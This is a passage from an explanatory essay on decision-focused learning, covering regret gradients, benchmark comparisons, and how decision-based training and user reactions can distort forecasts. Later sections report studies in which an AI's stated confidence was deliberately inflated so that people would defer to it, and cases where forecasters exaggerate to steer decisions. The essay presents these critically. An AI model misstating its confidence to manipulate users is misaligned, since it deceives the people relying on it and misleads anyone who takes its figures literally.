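Another approach keeps the true regret but adds random noise to the predictions during training. Suppose the noise on each road's prediction has a standard deviation of 3 minutes. With predictions of 28 and 25, the lorry takes the valley road about 24% of the time, and the expected regret is 7.6 minutes. If the valley prediction falls to 27, it takes the valley road about 32% of the time, and the expected regret falls to 6.8. Small changes in the prediction now change the expected regret. More noise makes the loss smoother but less like the true regret.

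The remaining task is to compute the gradient of this average. Silvestri and colleagues use the score-function method, also known as REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. It draws a noisy prediction *s*, runs the optimiser on it, and estimates the gradient as

regret(*s*) × (*s* − *ĉ*)/σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the draw is 30 and 24, the lorry takes the hill road and loses 10 minutes, and the estimate is about +2.2 for the valley road and −1.1 for the hill road. Training moves the predictions away from the draw that went badly. A single draw can mislead, but the estimates are right on average. To reduce their variability, Silvestri and colleagues standardise the regrets within each small batch of cases.

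This method treats the optimiser as a black box and uses only the regret of the decision it returns. It therefore works when the uncertain quantities appear in the constraints, as when a firm must meet an unknown demand, or when the costs are not linear. Of these methods, it is also the most similar to rewarding a human forecaster for the decision her forecast led to, because she learns how the decision turned out but is not told how her forecast should have differed. Earlier perturbation methods instead averaged the optimiser's decisions over the noise, which Silvestri and colleagues say limits them to predictions that enter the objective linearly.

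### Differentiating through the optimiser

Some decisions change gradually with the forecast, and for these an exact gradient exists. Suppose the grower has a fleet of lorries and sends a share *v* of them by the valley road. Each road slows down as more of the fleet uses it, by up to 10 minutes if every lorry takes it. With predicted empty-road times *a* for the valley and *b* for the hill, he minimises the average journey time:

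*v*(*a* + 10*v*) + (1 − *v*)(*b* + 10(1 − *v*))

At the best split, the derivative with respect to *v* is zero, which gives the optimality condition *a* − *b* + 40*v* − 20 = 0. If *a* rises by one minute, *v* has to fall by 1/40 to keep the equation true, so the middle factor of the gradient is −1/40. This calculation doesn't require tracing the steps the optimiser took to find the best split.

Donti and colleagues do the same for decisions with many variables and constraints. They write down the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem, and differentiate them. Solving the resulting linear equations shows how the best decision changes with each parameter of the model. The method works well when the objective is strongly convex, meaning curved upwards in every direction. The objective for choosing a single lorry's road has no such curvature,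 so developers add a small quadratic term to it. This only partly solves the problem. Even in the grower's fleet, every lorry takes the same road if the predicted times differ by more than 20 minutes, and the gradient is then zero again.

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, found a simpler expression for the same gradient. With *H* for the curvature of the objective and *J* for the matrix of constraints that bind at the chosen decision, the gradient of the regret with respect to the predictions is

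*P*(*ĉ* − *c*), where *P* = *H*⁻¹ − *H*⁻¹*J*ᵀ(*JH*⁻¹*J*ᵀ)⁻¹*JH*⁻¹

Training on squared error would use the prediction error *ĉ* − *c* directly. The matrix *P* rescales that error by the curvature and removes the parts that can't affect the decision.

In the fleet example, predictions of 28 and 25 against true times of 20 and 30 give errors of +8 and −5. Each error is the sum of a shared part, +1.5 on both roads, and a difference, +6.5 on the valley road and −6.5 on the other. The shared part can't affect the split, because making both roads look slower by the same amount favours neither. The only binding constraint is that the shares add up to one, so *P* removes the shared part. It also divides the rest by 20, which gives a gradient of +0.325 and −0.325. Calculating the regret directly gives a similar result. Lowering the valley prediction from 28 to 27 moves the valley share from 42.5%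 to 45% and cuts the regret from 2.11 minutes to 1.80, a drop close to 0.325.

The result requires a strictly convex objective, binding constraints that are not redundant, and a positive Lagrange multiplier on each binding inequality, so that a tiny change in the predictions doesn't change which constraints bind. Problems like the single lorry's don't have a strictly convex objective, so Lee and colleagues add the artificial quadratic term. The gradient often remains weak, so they also put back a controlled amount of the error that the projection removed. The theorem explains what decision-focused training does in smooth problems, but their method is partly a heuristic for route choices.

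### How much the decisions improve

Many standard tests use artificial data in which the costs are a polynomial function of the features, while the model is linear. The model can represent the true relationship when the polynomial has degree 1, but at higher degrees it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters would reproduce that relationship. The table compares the regret of models fitted first with that of decision-focused ones, as a percentage of the best achievable result.

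| Task | Source | Fitted first | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on a small grid, degree 2 | Lee and colleagues | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| The same, degree 8 | Lee and colleagues | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| Choosing among 50 items of unknown value | Silvestri and colleagues | 2.2% | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Choosing amounts of 10 items of unknown value and weight | Silvestri and colleagues | 40.3% | 37.7% to 38.5% |
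| Share portfolio, real prices | Lee and colleagues | 90.8% | 85.4% |

The gains are largest on long routes. In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026) tested routes that visit every stop once and return to the start. With 200 stops and costs of degree 4, routes planned from least-squares predictions cost 98% more on average than the best possible route. SPO+ reduced the excess to 16%, and their method reduced it to 10%. At degree 6, the excess was 178% with least squares and 26% with SPO+. These figures come from one training run per setting, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

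The choice of a linear model affects the results. Silvestri and colleagues say that such tests use linear regression because decision-focused learning is most promising when the model is misspecified. The figures therefore show what the method can do when the model is too simple for the data, and a developer with a more flexible model should expect a smaller benefit. Random forests, which can fit curved relationships, did about as well as SPO+ in Elmachtoub and Grigas's route tests once they had 5,000 training cases. In the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), fitting first had the lowest regret at degree 1, where the true relationship is linear. SPO+ was slightly worse, and the other decision-focused methods were considerably worse.

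Results on real data are fewer and more mixed. Donti and colleagues used more than eight years of records from an electricity grid, where a shortage of power cost 100 times as much as an equal surplus. Their method cut the cost of the schedules by 38.6% compared with a network trained on squared error, but by only 8.6% compared with one trained on squared error with extra weight on the costly cases. The much simpler change of adding weights therefore achieved most of the improvement. Their method also had the better average in all four settings of a second task, charging and discharging a battery as prices changed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The portfolio result in the table is similarly uncertain, because the decision-focused figure varied over five runs by about 7 percentage points either way, more than the gain itself.

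The newest decision-focused methods are not clearly better than SPO+ on small problems. On the grid at degree 8, regret was 4.2% for the projection method and 4.4% for SPO+, a difference well within the variation between runs. On the 50-item task, regret was 0.9% for the score-function method, 0.3% for SPO+ and 0.2% for a perturbation method designed for linear costs. But the score-function method can handle problems the others can't. On a production-planning task with whole-number quantities and quadratic costs, it cut regret by 45% compared with fitting first, and Silvestri and colleagues knew of no other decision-focused method that would work.

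### The cost of solving the problem again and again

Most of these methods run the optimiser on every training case in every pass through the data. This is practical on the small grid, where Lee and colleagues took under 10 seconds to train a model by fitting first, 42 to 49 seconds with SPO+, and 24 to 38 seconds with the projection method. With 200 stops, finding the best route takes more than a second, and each pass requires finding 1,000 routes. Zheng and colleagues took about 13 hours to train with SPO+ at degree 6, compared with a little over a second for the least-squares fit.

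Researchers have therefore looked for ways to call the optimiser less often. For several methods, Mandi and colleagues store earlier solutions and pick the best of those, solving the problem afresh only 5% of the time. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses dual variables, which measure how much the optimal value would change if a constraint were loosened slightly, to guide training. It reports much shorter training times on problems such as matching and shortest paths.

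Zheng and colleagues replace the optimiser with a neural network. They first train the network to turn costs into routes, then freeze it and train the predictive model through it. This is possible because the network's output changes smoothly with its input. Both stages together took under two minutes for 200 stops. The network can also replace the optimiser inside SPO+, where it cut the 13 hours to about 8 minutes. But its routes are only approximately optimal, and average regret rose from 26% to 35%.

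## What training on one decision does to the forecast

For the grower whose protection costs 20, Ruth's forecasts of 50% and 10% save an average of 5 a night. Suppose a developer builds a model with the same information as Ruth and trains it only on that grower's payoff. The model earns the same reward as Ruth if it gives her forecasts, but also if it forecasts 21% on the riskier nights and 19% on the safer ones, or 90% and 0%. In each case, the forecast is above the grower's threshold on the riskier nights and below it on the safer ones. These ties are possible because the decision reward is proper but not strictly proper.

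The table compares these forecasts. It includes the grower whose protection costs 70, and both growers take the forecasts at face value.

| Forecasts on riskier and safer nights | Mean cost if protection costs 20 | Mean cost if protection costs 70 | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% (honest) | 15 | 30 | 0.170 |
| 21% and 19% | 15 | 30 | 0.216 |
| 90% and 0% | 15 | 40 | 0.255 |
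| 30% every night | 20 | 30 | 0.210 |

Forecasts of 21% and 19% still save the first grower 5 a night, but their Brier score is worse than that of a constant 30%. Their expected score is 0.29² + 0.25, or about 0.334, on the riskier nights and 0.09² + 0.09, or about 0.098, on the safer nights. The average is 0.216, compared with 0.21 for the constant forecast. A user with good records could correct the forecasts by noticing that frost follows a forecast of 21% half the time and reading it as 50%.

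Forecasts of 90% and 0% do more harm, because they change what other people do. The grower whose protection costs 70 now protects on half the nights and loses an average of 10 on each of the others. His mean cost is 40, but it would have been 30 if he had ignored the forecasts. A neighbour who can protect for 5 should do so every night, but he doesn't when the forecast is 0%, so his mean cost rises from 5 to 7.5.

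Some of the damage to the forecast cannot be repaired. Suppose the instruments could divide the 50% nights into some at 70% and others at 30%. The original grower would protect on all of them, so the decision reward does not train the model to distinguish them. A grower whose protection costs 60 would benefit from the distinction, but he cannot recover it by keeping records, because the model gives both kinds of night the same forecast.

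Decisions with more options constrain the forecast more. If the grower also has the fans described earlier, his best action changes at about 13% and again at 30%. The model then has to put each forecast in the correct one of three ranges, but the forecast can still be any number within that range. Training would determine the forecast exactly only if the user's best action changed with every change in the forecast.

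Multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number also leaves the best decision unchanged when the objective is linear, as Liu's tutorial explains. The lorry takes the valley road whether the predicted times are 20 and 30 minutes, 2 and 3 minutes, or 2,000 and 3,000. A driver could use only the first pair to estimate his arrival time. Good decisions therefore don't guarantee accurate predictions. The reverse does hold, because the regret can't exceed the prediction error multiplied by a constant that depends on the available decisions.

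The free scale of the predictions can also disrupt training. Adding noise of 3 minutes gave the training algorithm a usable gradient when the model predicted 28 and 25 minutes. If the predictions drift up to 280 and 250, the same noise almost never changes which road is chosen, and the gradient vanishes again. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) proposes regularising the predicted costs to control their scale. On small test problems, this lowered regret in both categories tried. Without regularisation, a model could stop making a poor decision on its training cases and still make it on new ones.

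### Adding the decision to an accuracy score

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two rewards. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, trained models on a mixture of both and varied the proportions. Their models forecast by producing a set of possible outcomes, such as ten temperatures for tomorrow night. An optimiser then picks the action with the lowest average cost over that set. With *β* for the weight on the decision, the loss is

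(1 − *β*) × energy score + *β* × decision loss

The energy score is strictly proper and, for a single quantity, is the same as the continuous ranked probability score. The decision loss measures how badly the chosen action turned out. The mixture of the two is strictly proper for every *β* below 1, because any forecast other than the true distribution has a worse expected energy score than the true distribution and an expected decision loss at least as high.

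In theory, the developer can add the decision without weakening the incentive for honesty. The proof assumes exact averages, but computing the action from only *M* possible outcomes moves the optimum slightly. Raeth and Ludwig bound the shift by a constant times *β*/((1 − *β*)*M*). The shift is harmless for moderate *β*, but the bound grows without limit as *β* approaches 1.

The decision loss is useful because real models make errors, and the choice of loss influences where they make them. Training on the energy score weights outcomes by how often they occur, so a model may neglect an outcome that is rare but expensive.

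Raeth and Ludwig first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Outcomes fell into two clusters, and the user chose a level of protection against the upper one, which held 40% of the outcomes overall. Models trained on the energy score alone gave the upper cluster too little probability. As the weight on the decision rose, the average probability they gave that cluster moved towards 40%, and the chosen levels of protection came closer to the best ones. For some inputs, though, a high weight pushed the probability past its true value.

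They also removed the energy score altogether. The model still chose the right levels of protection, but its predicted outcomes moved to extreme values unlike the data, because nothing in the decision loss kept them close to it. The grower's forecasts of 90% and 0% illustrate the same problem.

The second task used weather records for an offshore wind farm in the Norwegian North Sea. The operator commits to a level of output six hours ahead and pays a penalty for any shortfall. Turbines shut down in winds above about 22 metres per second, so an unexpected storm cuts output from its maximum to zero, which happens in about 5% of cases. With *β* at 0.9 and a medium penalty, one of the two model types improved by 12% on the energy score and 11% on the decision loss in and around those storms.

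Raeth and Ludwig selected these cases by observed wind, which makes any model that has started to predict storms more often look better. But the energy score over all cases also improved at this penalty, so overpredicting storms can't be the whole explanation. The average decision loss over all cases barely changed. The other type of model improved consistently in storms only at the highest penalty, and its overall energy score worsened at every penalty.

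Forecasts became slightly worse in winds of 15 to 22 metres per second. The turbines run at full power throughout that range, so the operator's payoff is the same at 16 metres per second as at 21. The decision loss therefore provides almost no training signal there, and at *β* = 0.9 the energy score has only a tenth of its usual weight.

The third task was frost protection in Berlin, with forecasts made 24 hours ahead. Frost occurred in about a quarter of the cases, often enough for training on the energy score to work well around freezing point. Adding the decision loss made the energy score worse and left the average cost of the decisions almost unchanged, but it improved the model's predictions of what its decisions would cost. When protecting needlessly cost half as much as an unprotected frost, the gap between predicted and actual cost shrank by about 15%. With *β* above 0.5, some forecasts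 bunched together around freezing point and understated the uncertainty.

Adding a decision loss therefore seems most worthwhile when the expensive outcome is rare and the accuracy-trained model handles it badly. The developer has to find a suitable *β* by trial and error and needs a separate model for each user.

### Inflated returns on shares

Forecasts of share prices can drift a long way when the decision dominates. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, trained networks to predict the next day's return on each share in two American indices, the Dow Jones 30 and the S&P 100. An optimiser used the predictions to choose a portfolio *w*, the proportion of the money to put in each share, by maximising

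*w*·*μ̂* − *λw*ᵀ*Σw*

Here *μ̂* stands for the predicted returns, *Σ* for the covariance matrix, which records how the shares vary and move together, and *λ* for the investor's aversion to risk. If the investor can hold any amount of any share, including negative amounts, the best portfolio is *Σ*⁻¹*μ̂*/(2*λ*). The gradient of the investor's true payoff with respect to the forecasts is then

*Σ*⁻¹(*μ* − *μ̂*)/(2*λ*)

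where *μ* stands for the true expected returns. Training on squared error would use the error *μ* − *μ̂* by itself. The formula is what the projection of Lee, Jin and Lee becomes when no constraint binds.

Suppose the returns on two shares each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The forecast for share A is too low by 1, and the forecast for share B is correct. Training on squared error would raise A's forecast and leave B's alone. The decision gradient lowers B's forecast by 2.2 for every 2.8 that it raises A's. The shares are close substitutes, so the investor's choice depends mainly on the difference between their forecasts, and lowering B's correct forecast helps widen that difference quickly.

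This tilt can't by itself explain a lasting bias. The gradient is zero only when every forecast equals the true expected return, so a flexible enough model, trained until the gradient reached zero, would forecast accurately. The experiments' constraints, which the formula leaves out, seem a more likely source of bias than the covariance matrix. Holdings couldn't be negative, and their proportions had to add up to one. Under these rules, once the optimiser has put all the money into one share, raising that share's forecast further doesn't change the portfolio, so there is no gradient to bring the forecast back down.

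Lee, Bae and colleagues mixed squared error and decision loss in five proportions. As the weight on decision loss rose, the forecasts became too high for shares predicted to gain and too low for shares predicted to lose. Sorting shares by the model's own predictions produces some of this pattern, since a noisy forecast tends to be too high when it is high, but the biases are large enough to be hard to dismiss. With decision loss alone, forecasts were too high by 0.5 to 1.5 for the three shares with the largest average holdings, and too low by similar amounts for the three with the smallest. Large American shares gain a few hundredths of a per cent on an average day, so these errors are far larger than the quantity being forecast, even if the units are percentage points.

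Exaggerated forecasts also make the optimiser act as if the investor were less averse to risk. If a model multiplies all its forecasts by ten, the optimiser chooses the same portfolio as it would for an investor with a tenth of the risk aversion. Consistent with this, when individual holdings were not capped, portfolios based on forecasts trained for accuracy contained an average of 1.4 shares at the lowest risk aversion and 4.0 at the highest, while those based on forecasts trained on the decision loss contained exactly one share at every level.

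Lee, Bae and colleagues conclude that the biases are "features, not flaws", because the portfolios did better despite less accurate forecasts. Their results support only part of this conclusion. They compared Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to volatility, for two indices at four levels of risk aversion. Training on the decision did help, since the pure decision loss beat pure squared error in seven of the eight comparisons. But if the biases caused the gains, the most biased model should have done best. It did so in only two comparisons, and a mixture of the two losses did best in the other six.

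The ratios were also erratic. For the S&P 100 at the lowest risk aversion, they went from 0.73 to 0.74, 0.51, 0.39 and 1.18 as the weight on the decision rose from zero to one. Some separation between good and bad shares may well help the optimiser, but the extreme biases look more like errors that the decision loss does not penalise much than changes that improve the decision.

### When decision training wins

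A slanted forecast sometimes improves the decision. Suppose the grower has to order boxes the day before each harvest. A spare box costs him 1, and a missing box costs him 9 in wasted fruit. His best order is the number of boxes that will be enough nine times out of ten. Harvests average 100 boxes, and his model assumes they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The model learns only the mean, from 100 past harvests.

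Fitting first sets the mean to the average of past harvests, and the grower orders 12.8 boxes more than that. Decision training tries different means and keeps the one whose orders would have cost least in the past. The table gives approximate results for when the assumed standard deviation is right and for when the true one is 20.

| True standard deviation | Training | Typical forecast of the mean | Typical order | Expected regret per harvest |
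|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as assumed | Fitted first | 100 | 113 | 0.09 |
| 10, as assumed | Decision-focused | 100 | 113 | 0.26 |
| 20 | Fitted first | 100 | 113 | 9.6 |
| 20 | Decision-focused | 113 | 126 | 0.5 |

When the model is right, both methods target the same order, but the orders from decision training vary more from one set of records to another, and its regret is almost three times as high. This is because decision training ignores much of the information in the records. The average depends on the size of every harvest, while the cheapest order in hindsight depends only on where the top tenth of the harvests begins.

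When the true standard deviation is 20, the best order is 126. Fitting first estimates the mean correctly but still gives the wrong order, and more data won't help because the assumed standard deviation is wrong. Decision training can't correct the standard deviation either, so it overstates the mean by 13 boxes to reach the right order. The grower gains about 9 per harvest from this biased forecast, but a haulier who used it to plan his loads would expect 13 boxes too many.

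Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that this reversal holds for a broad class of problems. If the model is misspecified, the regret of either method may settle above zero as the data grow, and decision training settles at a level no higher than fitting first does. This part of the result is nearly true by definition, since decision training looks for the parameters with the lowest regret.

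The other half of the result is less obvious. If the model is well specified, the opposite of misspecified, both regrets shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records. Fitting first then does better in a strong sense. With enough data, the chance that the regret exceeds any given level is no higher for fitting first than for decision training. The argument starts from the fact that, close to the true parameters *θ*₀, the regret of estimated parameters *θ* is approximately

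½(*θ* − *θ*₀)ᵀ*H*(*θ* − *θ*₀)

where *H* is the curvature of the expected cost. Both methods have the same *H*, so the one with the smaller estimation error has the smaller regret. Fitting first uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, implies that no standard method has a smaller error in large samples.

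The theorem requires a smooth expected cost and a best decision that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it covers the boxes but not the choice between two roads. For linear problems like the roads, *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) cites a similar result by Hu, Kallus and Mao. When the model is well specified, regret approaches zero faster as the data grow if the model is fitted by squared error than if it is trained to minimise past regret directly. The strongest guarantee the paper reports for SPO+ in that setting is a bound proportional to *n*^(−1/4), which halves only with sixteen times as much data.

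Most models are slightly wrong, and how wrong they are affects whether decision training beats fitting first. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) finds that fitting first can keep its advantage when the model is nearly well specified. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) shows that the ranking depends on the size of the misspecification relative to the noise in the data. In the box example, with 100 records, decision training overtakes fitting first once the true standard deviation exceeds about 11.2. With 10,000 records, 10.1 is enough, because more data reduce the noise but not the error in the assumption. Decision training therefore helps most when a developer has a crude model and plenty of data, and it may do worse than fitting first when the model is good and records are few.

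A forecast that consists of one number can't always lead to the best decision, however it is slanted. *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investor who divides his money each year between a bank account that pays 5% and shares that may return anything from −100% to 170%, all equally likely. To make his wealth grow fastest in the long run, he should keep about 46.5% in the bank. But an optimiser that receives a single predicted return for the shares will put everything into them if the number is above 5% and everything into the bank if it is below. No single number leads to the right split, so the optimiser needs a range of possible returns.

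### Learning too much from hindsight

Decision training also works less well when data are scarce, because the regret on a training case depends on which decision turned out best that day, often by luck. Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023) call this measure empirical regret and show in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* that models can overfit to it.

One of their examples is a coffee stand whose owner decides each day whether to turn her chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate. Her few records come from cold days, when hot chocolate earned most, and warm days, when ice cream did. She has none from mild days, when cookies would probably be best. Empirical regret only requires the forecast for cookies to be lower than the forecast for the best product on each recorded day, so a model can meet the requirement by forecasting very low earnings from cookies at every temperature.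 It would then never recommend them. Squared error also leads to poor decisions in this example, so going back to training for accuracy wouldn't solve the problem.

Noise causes trouble even when records are plentiful. Suppose three roads all take 25 minutes on average. The first always takes exactly 25, and each of the others takes 15 or 35 with equal probability, independently. The steady road is quickest only when both others are slow, which happens one day in four. On the other three days, a variable road turns out to be quickest. Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith argue that training therefore adjusts the forecasts for variable quantities more often and can leave the forecasts for steady ones less accurate. The problem comes from learning from a limited sample. Over the whole distribution, the predictions that minimise the average empirical regret also minimise the true expected regret.

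They propose three repairs, each of which makes the comparison depend less on one day's luck:

- Compare the model's decision with one that would hold up well if the recorded costs were wrong by up to a set percentage.
- Compare it with the average of the *k* best decisions in hindsight, which would bring the cookies back into consideration.
- Average the regret over the *k* most similar days in the records, after blending each day's costs with those of the day in question.

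The first two repairs change only the benchmark, which doesn't depend on the forecast, so they don't change the gradient of the true regret. They affect training through substitute losses such as SPO+, whose gradients include the best decision in hindsight. In tests on three problems with two training methods, the repairs generally lowered regret on new cases, and training took about as long as it did without them.

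Another remedy is to use accuracy alongside decision quality in training. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients of both while training a model to allocate a budget. The two gradients often pointed in conflicting directions, and the accuracy gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long, so simply adding them would mostly follow accuracy. Their method scales both gradients to the same length before adding them, which gives them equal influence at the start of training. It achieved lower regret than the alternatives on three problems. In one version, the weight on accuracy shrinks during training until it has almost no influence, so the forecasts can again become inaccurate where this doesn't affect the decision.

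## Forecasts tuned to how people react to them

The proof that a decision reward is proper assumes that the user takes the forecast at face value. Many people instead mix a forecast with their own expectations. Suppose the original grower, whose decision threshold is 20%, privately puts the chance of frost at 5%. When he hears a forecast of *p*, he moves halfway towards it:

belief = (0.05 + *p*)/2

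The forecaster has better instruments and rightly believes the chance is 30%. If she says 30%, the grower's estimate ends up at 17.5% and he leaves the sprinklers off, with an expected loss of 30. If she says 40%, his estimate ends up at 22.5% and he turns them on, at a cost of 20. A decision reward therefore pays her 10 more on average for exaggerating than for being honest. She exaggerates for the grower's benefit, since she wants the same outcome he does, unlike a forecaster on commission from a sprinkler company.

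Any forecast above 35% persuades him, so she earns the same for saying 40% or 90%. If she wanted him to end up believing exactly 30%, she would have to say 55%. Sometimes she would have to understate the probability instead. Suppose he privately expected 35% and she believed 10%. An honest forecast would leave him at 22.5%, and he would protect the crop needlessly. To prevent that, she would have to say less than 5%.

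The inflated number misleads anyone who takes it at face value. A neighbour whose protection costs 35 should do nothing when the chance of frost is 30%. If he hears 40%, he pays 35 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Exaggeration also harms the hesitant grower if his doubts are justified. He may have noticed fog drifting into the orchard, which the forecaster can't see, in which case 17.5% may be the better estimate.

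There is some evidence that people are less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 cases, from 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. It reports that each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%.

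### Fitting an AI's confidence to its users

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, made an AI's advice look more confident than it was. Participants chose between two answers by placing a pointer on a scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, with the middle meaning they had no idea. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move their pointer. The four tasks were dating a painting, recognising a city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing a person's income bracket from census data. The "AI" advice was based on the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

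The researchers first modelled how people react to advice, using nearly 7,900 answers from 246 participants. People changed their answers only about half the time, so the model has two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their answer, and another predicts by how much. Both use the person's initial confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the person and the AI agree, and personal details such as age and education.

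They then looked for the most helpful way to distort the AI's confidence. If *A* is the log-odds of the AI's preferred answer, the user sees a confidence of

1/(1 + e^(−(*αA* + *β*)))

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the displayed confidence equals the original confidence. A larger *α* makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and a larger *β* raises its minimum, which is 73% when *β* is 1. The AI's preferred answer never changes. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the values that gave the best logarithmic score for the user's predicted final answer. The fitted *β* was large, so the displayed confidence was always high.

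Scoring the user's final belief limits the exaggeration, because the forecaster also loses points for persuading him too far. For the hesitant grower, this reward would be highest at 55%, while the decision reward is equally high at 40% and 90%.

In the main test, 50 new American participants per task saw either the original or the modified advice. Modifying the advice improved participants' accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The gains were larger for paintings (where the advice was right 90% of the time) and cities (87%) than for sarcasm and income (both 78%). Among British participants, the modification raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

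A further test on paintings suggests why it worked. Some participants saw advice at a fixed strength, so they couldn't tell how sure the AI was on a particular question. Each group had 23 to 28 people.

| Advice shown | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Fitted exaggeration | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Always halfway to certainty | 63.2% | 79.8% |
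| Always close to certainty | 70.3% | 81.5% |

After adjusting for participants' initial answers, the gain was 19 points with the original advice, 28.5 with the fitted version and 29.1 with advice that always expressed near-certainty. The fitted version therefore did not help people judge when to trust the AI any better than constant near-certainty did. It seems to have worked mainly by making them defer more often to an AI that was more accurate than they were. They would have done even better by copying every answer, since the advice was right 90% of the time.

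Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that "the AI can mislead the user" and write that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts, and the advice they gave was generally more accurate than the participants' own answers. They also assumed that people's reactions stay the same over time. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration.

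### What happens when users take the number seriously

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which an AI's overconfidence did harm. In the first, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The calibrated AI raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more good advice from the underconfident one. Only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem.

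The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference from the earlier study. People working alone got 65% of these photographs right, and the AI did only slightly better, so deferring to it more often helped little. On the paintings, the advice was far more accurate than the participants' own judgments, so deferring more often helped. A developer who inflates an AI's confidence is therefore assuming that the AI is much more accurate than the user, which may not be true for an expert user or an unusually hard case.

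Telling people about the miscalibration didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback during ten practice tasks. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration. Those with the overconfident AI followed less bad advice but also rejected more good advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly more than without the disclosure. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before.

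With enough feedback, people can learn to correct the number. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence and asked them to judge whether its answer was right. With an overconfident AI, their judgments were 55% accurate in the first ten rounds and 87% accurate in the last ten of fifty. The researchers describe the learning with a simple model:

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of its stated confidence

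Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is her sensitivity to its confidence. After each round, she adjusts both in proportion to her error. Exaggeration lowers *b* over time. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

The task made learning easy. Participants found out immediately whether the AI was right, had no useful information of their own, and saw very different confidence levels for right and wrong answers. A grower who hears one forecast a night, with frost on only some nights, would learn more slowly. But if he does learn that "40%" means 30%, he will again end up at 17.5% and leave the sprinklers off. The forecaster would then have to exaggerate more, and the grower would learn to discount her forecasts more. In the end, he might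 learn from her number only whether she wants him to protect the crop. Public warnings carry a similar risk, since false alarms can make the public trust a forecaster less.

The stated number may also matter less than other parts of the advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and that the quality of its explanation substantially changed the effect.

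### Training a model for a user who can ignore it

A developer can also change the model itself to suit the user. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) considers a user who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the task himself. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The user always gets the task right when he solves it himself, but 0.5 is subtracted for his effort, so he scores 0.5. If the AI's answer is right with probability *q*, accepting it scores 2*q* − 1 on average. The user trusts the AI's stated confidence, so he should accept its answer when that confidence is at least 75%.

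The AI's accuracy matters only when the user accepts its answer. A model with limited capacity might therefore do better by neglecting the cases the user will solve anyway. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise a formula for the team's expected utility and compared them with models trained on the logarithmic score. They used simulated users and six datasets: two artificial, two on credit risk, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital.

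The plan worked on one artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea. A linear model lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy, but the utility the team actually achieved rose from 0.593 to 0.654. Across two types of model and six datasets, the formula's expected utility rose in ten of twelve comparisons, but accuracy fell in eleven and the utility actually achieved fell in nine, including all eight on real data.

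The formula explains much of this. When the user accepts an answer, it gives the model a score of

2*h* − 1

where *h* is the probability the model gave to the true answer. This is the linear score again, the improper rule that Gneiting and Raftery warned about. If the model's preferred answer is right with probability *q* and the model states a confidence of *p*, its expected score is (2*q* − 1)(2*p* − 1). For any *q* above one half, this keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. The table shows a case where the answer is right 80% of the time.

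| Stated confidence | User's action | Expected score in training | Utility the team really expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Solve | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% (honest) | Accept | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100% | Accept | 0.60 | 0.60 |

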